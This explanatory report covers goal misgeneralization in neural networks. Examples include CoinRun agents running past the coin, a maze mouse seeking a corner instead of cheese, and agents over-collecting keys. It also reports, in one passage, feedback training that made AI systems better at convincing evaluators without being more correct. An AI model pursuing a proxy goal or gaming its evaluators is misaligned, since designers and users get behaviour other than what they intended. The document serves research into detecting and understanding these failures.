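# Which goal a neural network learns when its training data fit several

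## Why the training data can leave the goal undecided

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers choose a training objective, which scores the network's performance on the training data, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve that score. Developers do not write the rules the network follows. The score depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that follow quite different rules can score the same.

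Some networks are image classifiers, which take a picture and output a label. The objective measures how well these labels match the ones people gave the training pictures. Other networks control an agent that takes a series of actions in a game or some other environment. The agent's policy maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities for the possible actions. In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number called the reward after each action, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

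The intended goal is what the designer wants the network to pursue, or the rule the designer wants it to follow. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for the same behaviour on all or nearly all of the training data. For example, if a coin always lies at the end of a game level, "get the coin" and "go to the end" call for the same moves. Underspecification means that the training data fit several goals or rules equally well. The network still ends up following one of them, or some mixture.

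### Nine kinds of picture

Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes, but the training set contains only red triangles labelled 1, green squares labelled 2 and blue circles labelled 3. These data leave open whether colour or shape determines the label. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built their experiments in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* on grids of this kind, modelled on a card-sorting test that measures how well a person can switch from one sorting rule to another.

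| | Triangle | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 by colour, 2 by shape | 1 by colour, 3 by shape |
| Green | 2 by colour, 1 by shape | 2 | 2 by colour, 3 by shape |
| Blue | 3 by colour, 1 by shape | 3 by colour, 2 by shape | 3 |

A network that goes by colour and a network that goes by shape both get every training picture right, but they give different labels to all six remaining cells. Each of those cells can take any of three labels, so there are 3^6 = 729 ways to complete the table. Sixty-four of these use the colour label or the shape label in every cell. Two of the 64 are "go by colour" and "go by shape", and the other 62 use colour for some cells and shape for others. The remaining 665 give at least one cell a label that matches neither its colour nor its shape, such as 3 for a red square.

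*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states that with k labels and n possible inputs, m of them observed, exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with the observations, and that these functions split evenly among the labels at any unobserved input. In the grid, 243 of the 729 completions label a red square 1, 243 label it 2, and 243 label it 3. After training, a learner with no initial preference among the completions would therefore still have only a one-in-three chance of labeling a red square correctly. Ten thousand more red triangles would not help, since all 729 completions already give red triangles the same label.

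When several goals fit the training data equally well, the one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever in the architecture, initialisation and training method makes some solutions more likely than others that fit the same data. Experience with earlier problems does not remove the need for a preference from outside the data. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to those problems, because they are also just observations and do not determine what the next problem will look like.

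Developers usually test a trained network on a randomly held-back part of the data, but this does not show which rule the network has learned, because the held-back data come from the same source and have the same gaps. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort. On out-of-distribution pictures (ones unlike the training data), where the objects were in other places, it fell to random guessing because it had learned to go by location.

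Location was a shortcut here, an easily learned feature that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. Using location counts as a failure only because people meant the network to use shape, and nothing in the training pictures indicates that intention.

Some shortcuts arise because the training data favour them, rather than from underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement that the rest of the image might not contain, so a network that ignored them could well have scored worse. If so, the data favour the shortcut, and every training run should show the same defect. Underspecification instead leads to differences between training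 runs. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The networks did equally well on held-back data but behaved differently on tests designed to examine them under other conditions.

### Situations that separate two goals

For agents the same idea needs a little more care, because an agent can often serve a goal equally well in several ways. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply a definition. Their running example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually lies. Each layout of the maze is a level. Write Best(R, θ) for the set of policies that earn the highest expected total reward in level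 θ when the reward function is R. (Later rewards count for somewhat less than early ones.) With R for the true goal and R′ for the proxy, the level fails to separate the two when

Best(R′, θ) ⊆ Best(R, θ),

that is, when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level separates the goals when at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a threshold C, so that they can ask for a shortfall of more than C. They call such levels "distinguishing"; the broader term used here is a separating situation, any input or environment in which two goals call for different behaviour.

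The definition is deliberately asymmetric. Suppose the cheese lies on every shortest path to the corner. A mouse that heads straight for the corner then reaches the cheese as quickly as possible, so training in this level never penalises the proxy goal of reaching the corner. A mouse that stops at the cheese does badly on the proxy goal, but this doesn't help the designer, who needs levels in which pursuing the proxy goal reduces reward.

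Let α be the share of separating levels in training. If α is zero, the goal is fully underspecified because no training example separates the true goal from the proxy. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly then gets a perfect score, and further training on the same levels cannot penalize it. If α is small but above zero, a policy with the best possible score has to pursue the true goal on the separating levels, but real training stops short of the optimum. Suppose training gets within some tolerance of the best score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that if α is no larger than this tolerance, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy on every level. For example, if one level in a thousand separates the goals, ignoring the true goal lowers the average score by at most a thousandth. The theorem establishes that training can produce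 such a policy but not how often it will, which depends on the inductive bias.

Training data can leave the goal undecided when situations that distinguish two goals are rare. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An agent in a grid world gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact and are useful only while monsters remain. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so "collect shields" did nearly as well as "collect shields while there are monsters". In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so what it had learned lay between the two goals. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without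 monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that when two such goals diverge substantially outside training, a method that may return any agent fully capable in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

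### Wrong goal, lost skill, wrong reward

An agent may do badly in a new situation because it has lost competence, or because it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent earned reward by following it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent's goal misgeneralized. It skilfully followed the bot past every obstacle and was penalized repeatedly, even though its inputs included its own past reward. It scored lower this way than when it got stuck, since an agent that does nothing in this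 game usually ends near zero.

Shah and colleagues define an agent's goal by its behaviour. An agent "pursues" a goal, in their sense, if it performs some task well, whether or not it represents that task internally. They also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training would get it to do the task. Otherwise the failure is again one of competence.

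A badly specified reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making the answers any more correct. There the training signal itself favoured the wrong behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two problems by the agent's score on its training reward. Unwanted behaviour scores high when the reward is badly specified, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores low. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that one system can have both problems.

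### What a conflict test can show

To find out which goal or cue a network follows, researchers train it and then run what this report calls a conflict test, which presents situations where the candidate goals or cues lead to different answers. In the grid, they would show the network a red square and see whether it answers 1, 2 or something else. A network that goes only by colour matches the colour labels in all nine cells and the shape labels in three.

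The best-known conflict test in vision uses pictures that combine the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Its standard score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the first hardly responds to either cue.

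Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that when cues conflict in a doctored picture, a network may follow one because it is more conspicuous there, even if it relies on something else in ordinary pictures. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard image network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the pictures into small patches and shuffling them. However, shuffling may do more damage overall than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimated how much each distortion reduces the differences between categories, then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with warping, which suppresses shape, at equal severity. All five convolutional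 networks they tested (networks that scan a picture with small repeated filters) lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. This result covers only those two distortions, and others might reverse it.

A conflict test is still the right way to find out which goal a network has learned, because the question is what the network does when two goals call for different behavior. The result applies only to the situations tested and the alternatives the experimenter thought to include. It doesn't show how much the network relies on each cue when the cues agree, or why the network followed one cue over the other when they conflicted.

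### Cues and goals

A classifier labels an input by some property of it, while an agent pursues a goal over many steps and can take new routes to it. Langosco and colleagues note that one can separate skill from goal in reinforcement learning, but that the two are hard to separate in classification. Skill here is roughly knowledge of how the environment works, and goal is knowledge of what brings reward.

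One can test whether "goal" is the right word for what a small trained agent has. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. If an agent has something like stable preferences, a single score for each object should predict which of any two it will reach more often. Scores fitted on some of the pairs correctly predicted 89.73% of the rest, compared with about half by chance. Training had not required this consistency, and it is decent evidence that these agents do more than react to whatever is nearest.

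The same experiments give a reason not to assume that results from classifiers hold for agents. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes generally relied more on shape than on colour, whereas the classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues trained on pictures of coloured shapes relied much more on colour. The two studies also differ in their images, networks and training, so the contrast does not prove that the difference comes from acting rather than labelling.

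### Suspected causes

Researchers suspect that four things influence which solution a network adopts. The first is simplicity. Trained networks tend to adopt rules that are simple by some stated measure, a tendency called simplicity bias, although what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the rule. The second is availability (or salience), which is how easily a given network picks up a feature from its input, for example because the feature covers more of the picture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes availability from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Architecture may also matter. Hermann and colleagues found little undue reliance on the more available feature in purely linear networks, but clear undue reliance as soon as they added a single layer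 of nonlinear units. The fourth is random initialisation. The seed determines the network's starting weights, which can lead otherwise identical training runs to different solutions.

Earlier training complicates all four. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents that had learned to seek one object and then another still favoured features of the first object, even where the second task did not reward those features.

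## The coin at the end of the level: place or object

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels at random, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues altered three of these games so that pursuing a proxy goal would work as well in training as pursuing the intended one, or almost as well. They then changed the levels so that the two goals required different behaviour.

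They trained the agents for all three games in the same way. Each agent saw only the current screen's pixels and had no memory of earlier screens. Its policy was a deep convolutional network. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

### CoinRun

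In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching it ended the episode and gave a reward of 10, the only reward available. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward, which makes this a case of full underspecification. For the conflict test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random spot within the agent's reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

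This happened consistently across random seeds. Underspecification can show up as differences between training runs, as it did for D'Amour and colleagues, but if the inductive bias favors one goal strongly enough, every run can learn that goal. Comparing runs then won't reveal that the data also fit other goals.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in varying shares of the training levels. When the share was just 2% (about 2,000 out of 100,000 levels), the agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. An agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2% of the available reward, or 0.2 points per level on average, and somewhat less in practice because it would bump into some of the coins. Under the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training that stops within 2% of the best score could still end with such an agent.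 In CoinRun this small loss was enough to change the agents' behaviour substantially, but later work on rare separating levels shows that a small loss isn't always enough.

An agent that ignores coins will still collect some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often it would have run into an invisible one. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline implies. The coin therefore had some influence on them, and "move right" describes most but not quite all of what they had learned.

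### The actor and the critic

PPO trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which gives the probability of each action. The critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current screen onwards. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic's estimate. The critic's estimates therefore influence the policy, but the agent does not use them when it chooses a move. In these agents, the actor and the critic shared most of the network and had separate layers only at the end.

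In the training levels, the coin was beside a wall, at the furthest point to the right that the agent could reach. Langosco and colleagues separated the coin, the wall and that point in two steps.

They began with the coin and the wall. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and recorded the critic's estimate for each. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The critic had therefore come to associate reward with the end of the level and not with the coin. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. (The maps alone would not rule out that the coin mattered a little.)

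To test whether the agent was seeking the end wall or just moving right, the researchers let it walk through the wall. If the actor sought the situations where the critic's estimates were highest, the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so the agent moved away from the position the critic rated best. The critic's proxy was therefore reaching the wall, while the actor's was moving right.

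Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases. Part of this difference may come from what each half of the network has to output, rather than from the network's structure. The actor had to learn which button to press, and pressing right was a good answer nearly everywhere. The critic had to learn a number that was correctly highest on the last few screens before the reward, all of which showed the wall. Training episodes ended at the coin, so nothing in training had shaped either output for the space beyond the wall.

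The mismatch means that checking an agent's value estimates may not be enough to fix its goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor might pursue a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right values.

### Cheese in the corner

The second game is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. The mazes varied, but in training the cheese always lay in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese at a random place in the test mazes, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. As in CoinRun, the agent had learned a place and not an object. (They also ran a maze with a yellow line as the target, which sets colour against shape.)

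To weaken the link between cheese and corner, Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in the top right, using a larger region for each new agent. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But location kept affecting their behaviour until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. Going to the corner no longer guarantees reaching the cheese once the region is bigger than a single square.

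### Keys and chests

The third game is a maze with keys and chests, adapted from a Procgen game called Heist. The agent picks up keys by walking over them and opens a chest by walking into it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys would do well, because it would soon come across a chest. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half of the keys useless.

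The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although this delayed the reward and gained nothing. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in its inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this with chests still unopened.

The proxy goal is harder to state here than in the other games, because an agent that pursued only keys would have no reason to visit chests, and this one did. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as getting as many keys as possible and opening a chest now and then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who later used the same kind of game, simply counted the keys the mouse carried. Their separating levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse with more than three keys had collected too many.

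A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, contains a cleaner example of the same kind. In ordinary Heist levels, the agent has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open the locks between it and a gem. A test maze had no locks, and the three keys and the gem were in four separate arms. The trained agent still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time, even though that key had only been useful for opening a lock on the way to the gem.

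### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

In all three games the agents looked competent, and Langosco and colleagues propose a way to make that judgement precise. Take the path τ that an agent follows in the new environment and compare two explanations of it. One is that the agent was heading for some goal R, and the other is that it was a "device", which just follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over many possible goals or many possible devices d:

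p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each goal or device before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low but p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

They tested this in a 20 by 20 grid with paths they had constructed themselves. When a path led efficiently to the goal's former location, they calculated a 99.99% probability that it came from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. The method separates the two failures well, but someone has to list the possible goals beforehand, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate these probabilities for the Procgen games, where the evidence for goal misgeneralization is the agents' observed behaviour.

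### Guesses about which proxy wins

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, the training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves and fail in new levels. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. They expect almost any realistic task to meet both conditions, so they expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive bias.

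They guess that the proxy a network ends up with will tend to be easier to learn than the intended goal. It may rely on features that are simpler, or that the network is biased towards for some other reason. Or it may be denser, meaning that the agent can fulfil it more often. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love, which come up much more often.

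The experiments test only part of this. Placing some coins at random and enlarging the cheese region both test the condition about correlation, and they show that the agent follows the proxy less when the proxy fits the training levels less well. But no experiment varies simplicity or density while keeping the rest fixed. "Move right" does seem simpler than "find the coin", but nobody measured the simplicity of the two goals independently of which one the agent learned, so the explanation risks being circular.

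Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests. But each opened chest uses up a key, so in a training episode where the agent uses all its keys, it collects exactly as many keys as it opens chests. Keys come earlier than chests, and an unskilled agent will pick up some keys it never uses, but the difference in frequency is not large. The agent also never received a reward for picking up a key, so if density matters here, it must work through something other than more frequent reward, perhaps because picking up a key reliably came shortly before a reward.

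*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an informal post from 2022, suggests why simplicity might matter. A goal that is simple to encode fixes fewer of the network's parameters. In a space with three parameters, the networks that pursue a goal fixing one parameter form a surface, while those that pursue a goal fixing two form only a line. A training algorithm that wanders through the space is more likely to hit the surface. The post's example is CoinRun, where a network should learn "go to the end of the level" rather than the longer goal "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level".

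One might object that this comparison shows little, because the longer goal is just the shorter one with something added. The designer wanted "go to the coin", and whether that takes more parameters than "go right" is still an open question. The post presents the idea as an untested suspicion, and one reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many parameters they take up. An agent that finds early in training that moving right is rewarded may have little left to gain from learning about coins.

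### When the proxy no longer earns full reward

On a simple account of how reward and inductive bias interact, training eliminates every goal that earns less than full reward, and the bias then selects one of those that remain. This works well enough for the maze with the cheese always in the same corner square, where "go to the corner" and "get the cheese" earn the same reward. If the cheese can instead be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region of squares in the top right, a mouse that goes to the corner and stops there will often miss it. On this account, training should therefore eliminate that goal and leave a mouse that looks for cheese wherever it is.

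Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained in this way. They ran it in thousands of mazes with the cheese outside the 5 by 5 region, and kept those with a "decision square", a fork where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The network followed neither goal reliably. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, went towards the corner in many of the others, and in some reached neither.

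The mouse's choice was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict it from the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and from the distance between the fork and the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The model was right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, and without it the accuracy fell to 75.9%. Cheese attracted the mouse more strongly when it lay nearer to where the cheese had been in training. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the top right, but in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

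The straight-line distance from fork to cheese is a stranger factor, because a mouse that cared only about getting its reward quickly would count steps and ignore how close the cheese is through a wall. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023), in the post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, report that they proposed checking for this effect before the project began. They expected it from shard theory, which holds that training produces a collection of drives that different situations activate, instead of a single goal. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Leaving the factor out lowers the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues also examined 13 networks with different cheese regions and found that the factor's effect was in the expected direction in only nine, while the effects of the other two distances were in the expected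 direction in all 13.

A defender of the tie-breaker account could reply that the rule "go to the top right, and take the cheese once it is close" also earns full reward in the training mazes, so the bias may have favoured it over the others that tied. That seems right. In the grid of coloured shapes, the corresponding rules are the 62 that use colour in some cells and shape in others. But if every such mixture is a candidate, the account no longer predicts much, because the many mixtures lead to different behaviour in almost every new maze. The maze network is evidence against the idea that the candidates are a short list of single goals, each holding in every situation. The networks trained with cheese in a region of one or two squares on a side fit that idea better, since they did not pursue cheese outside the top right at all.

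Mixtures of goals seem to be common. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) used a simple environment in which the agent's input could specify some goals explicitly but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain why an agent chose one over another. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act as an implicit instruction about which goal to pursue. The three distances in the maze could be an example of such features, and they are unusually easy to identify. If the deciding features are less obvious, an agent could easily pursue the intended goal in every scene of a small conflict test but fail to pursue it in scenes that weren't tested.

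### Finding the cheese inside the network

A mouse that passes the cheese might not have detected it. Mini and colleagues could check this by looking at the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given screen. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Each channel is a rough map of the screen.

Turner and colleagues started by running the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". If a network had only two activations, say (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector would be (1, 1). They computed it once, with the mouse at its starting square, and then subtracted it from the activations wherever the mouse went in that maze. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the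 cheese at the fork. Adding the vector had no effect. As a control, they tried random numbers of a similar size, which instead made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent.

Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Eleven channels, identified by eye, tracked the cheese in this way. To test whether the mouse's decisions depended on them, the researchers replaced their activations with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in a different place, it changed the move in 40%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they also carry a little other information.

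Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by editing the map. They set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, in channel 55, to a large positive value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps that lead straight to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 for editing all eleven channels. Putting actual cheese on the target square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

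It is debatable whether these experiments found a goal. A reader of the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner and colleagues replied that any motivation must ultimately be made of such parts, and that by "motivation" they mean the whole circuit that draws the mouse to a target. The results with the cheese vector partly support the reader's suspicion. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. The experiments do show that the network keeps track of the cheese and can act on it. It has therefore learned what cheese is even though the mouse doesn't go there in some mazes, and the preference for the corner must come from how later parts of the network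 weigh the corner against the cheese, which remains unexplained.

Other agents do not necessarily have a separate set of channels for each target at a similar depth. In the Heist network of the Cape Town thesis, the first layer did have channels that specialised in detecting the blue key, the red key or the gem. Later layers combined these signals, so that the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, only with different strengths. The agent normally chose the blue key 93% of the time, but adding one constant to every activation in one of these later layers made it choose the green key 94% of the time.

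## The yellow line: colour or shape, over a thousand training runs

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxy goal was a direction or a place. Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment in which position could not help the agent. They trained it in mazes where the target was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Going to the line and going to the yellow object had earned the same reward in training, but now they required different moves. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). Langosco and colleagues concluded that it generalised by colour rather than shape.

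In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested whether agents favour colour because it is already in the pixels, while a network has to learn to work out shape. They trained more than 1,000 agents, tested them in over 10 million episodes, and arrived at a different explanation.

### A line that often vanished

The original mazes had up to 25 by 25 squares. The game draws each screen at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 by 64, in which a square of a large maze is two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, in 100 randomly chosen levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The objects that survived were one to four coloured pixels.

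So in many of the original tests, the agent had no line to choose. The shrinking also hid the target in many training levels, so the agent may have learned a search routine, such as following the left wall, as well as going to the line. Two smaller flaws were that the line and the gem were slightly different yellows and that the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version in which every maze was 5 by 5 and both objects were always visible. They redrew the objects in pure colours. They also removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to repeat the experiment hundreds of times.

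They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4, and one that moved at random needed 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when they made the second object invisible, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

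### One hundred agents and three lines

The first agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. The next 100 agents differed only in the random seed, and each was tested on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the gem and remained competent. Several were just as competent but had no preference.

Next they gave the same 100 agents a green line instead of a red one. Many now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups stayed competent. With a blue line, some agents lost competence.

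This casts doubt on the original conclusion that the agents had simply learned to value colour over shape. If they had, changing the line from red to green should not have mattered, since neither is yellow. The result also shows a weakness in checking a finding by repeating it with new seeds. Langosco and colleagues had seen the preference for the gem in several training runs, and most of the 100 agents showed it too. Most of the agents behaved alike when the line was red, and only a second conflict test showed that they had learned different things.

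### Why one agent can seem to prefer both colour and shape

The agent receives each screen as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with values from 0 to 255. Yellow is encoded as full red plus full green, so a yellow pixel is (255, 255, 0), while a red one is (255, 0, 0) and a green one is (0, 255, 0). An agent trained to find a yellow line could therefore learn to detect it in the red grid, in the green grid or in both. All three options earn full reward, so the training data don't determine which one the agent learns.

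Which objects show up in each grid is easiest to work out on a black background, where all three values are 0:

| Test | Visible in the red grid | Visible in the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line or yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line or green line | Red line only | Green line only |

When an agent that relies on the green grid chooses between a red line and a yellow gem, only the gem shows up, so the agent goes to it and seems to prefer colour. When the line is green, both objects show up equally brightly, so the same agent can go to the one with the shape it was trained on and seems to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red grid does the reverse. Both agents' choices depend on how the game encodes colour, which someone watching the screen would not notice.

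The explanation works only if the agents learned something about shape. Otherwise, nothing would lead an agent to favour the line when both objects are visible in its grid.

It also doesn't explain why hardly any of the first set of agents preferred the red line. If some relied on red and others on green, the red line should have divided them as the green line did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the mazes' textured backgrounds were responsible, because their colours are unevenly spread across the three grids and can make an object easier to detect in one grid than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more similar. The background apparently influenced which grid the agents relied on, even though it had no bearing on the reward.

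### What the colour grids do not explain

With black backgrounds, a choice between a red line and a green line should show which grid an agent relies on. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both grids. If the explanation is right, agents that favoured the green line should also have favoured the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to the two preferences and got an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second.

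The researchers had expected a closer fit. The gap is too large to be chance in the tests, which shifts a measured preference by only about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 mazes per agent. A straight line may be the wrong shape for preferences that level off near 20% and 80%, but the explanation clearly fails for some agents. Agent-8894, named for its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent relying only on the green grid would have preferred the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent learned about both shape and greenness and gave shape more weight.

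A further experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where the target is visible in only one grid. Because the agents had no choice of grid, the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly between the two. The researchers say they cannot explain this. One clue may be that some of these agents chose a red line over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time, which is more often than if they had merely ignored the other line. They may have been avoiding the unfamiliar colour, perhaps treating it as a wall. If so, the green component of a yellow line could have led some of them to avoid it too, though nobody has tested this.

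The channel explanation therefore accounts for much of the behaviour in this maze, but it does not show that networks in general have no preference between colour and shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect more complex agents that learn from images to have such a preference, and they note that real scenes seldom contain the pure colours the effect depends on.

### One agent in 512

White is visible in all three grids, so there are even more ways to solve the task when the target is white. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and looked for outliers in the resulting 22 measurements of preference and competence.

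Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. An agent that relied only on the blue grid would do this, because a yellow line doesn't show up there. Two other agents did not prefer a white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

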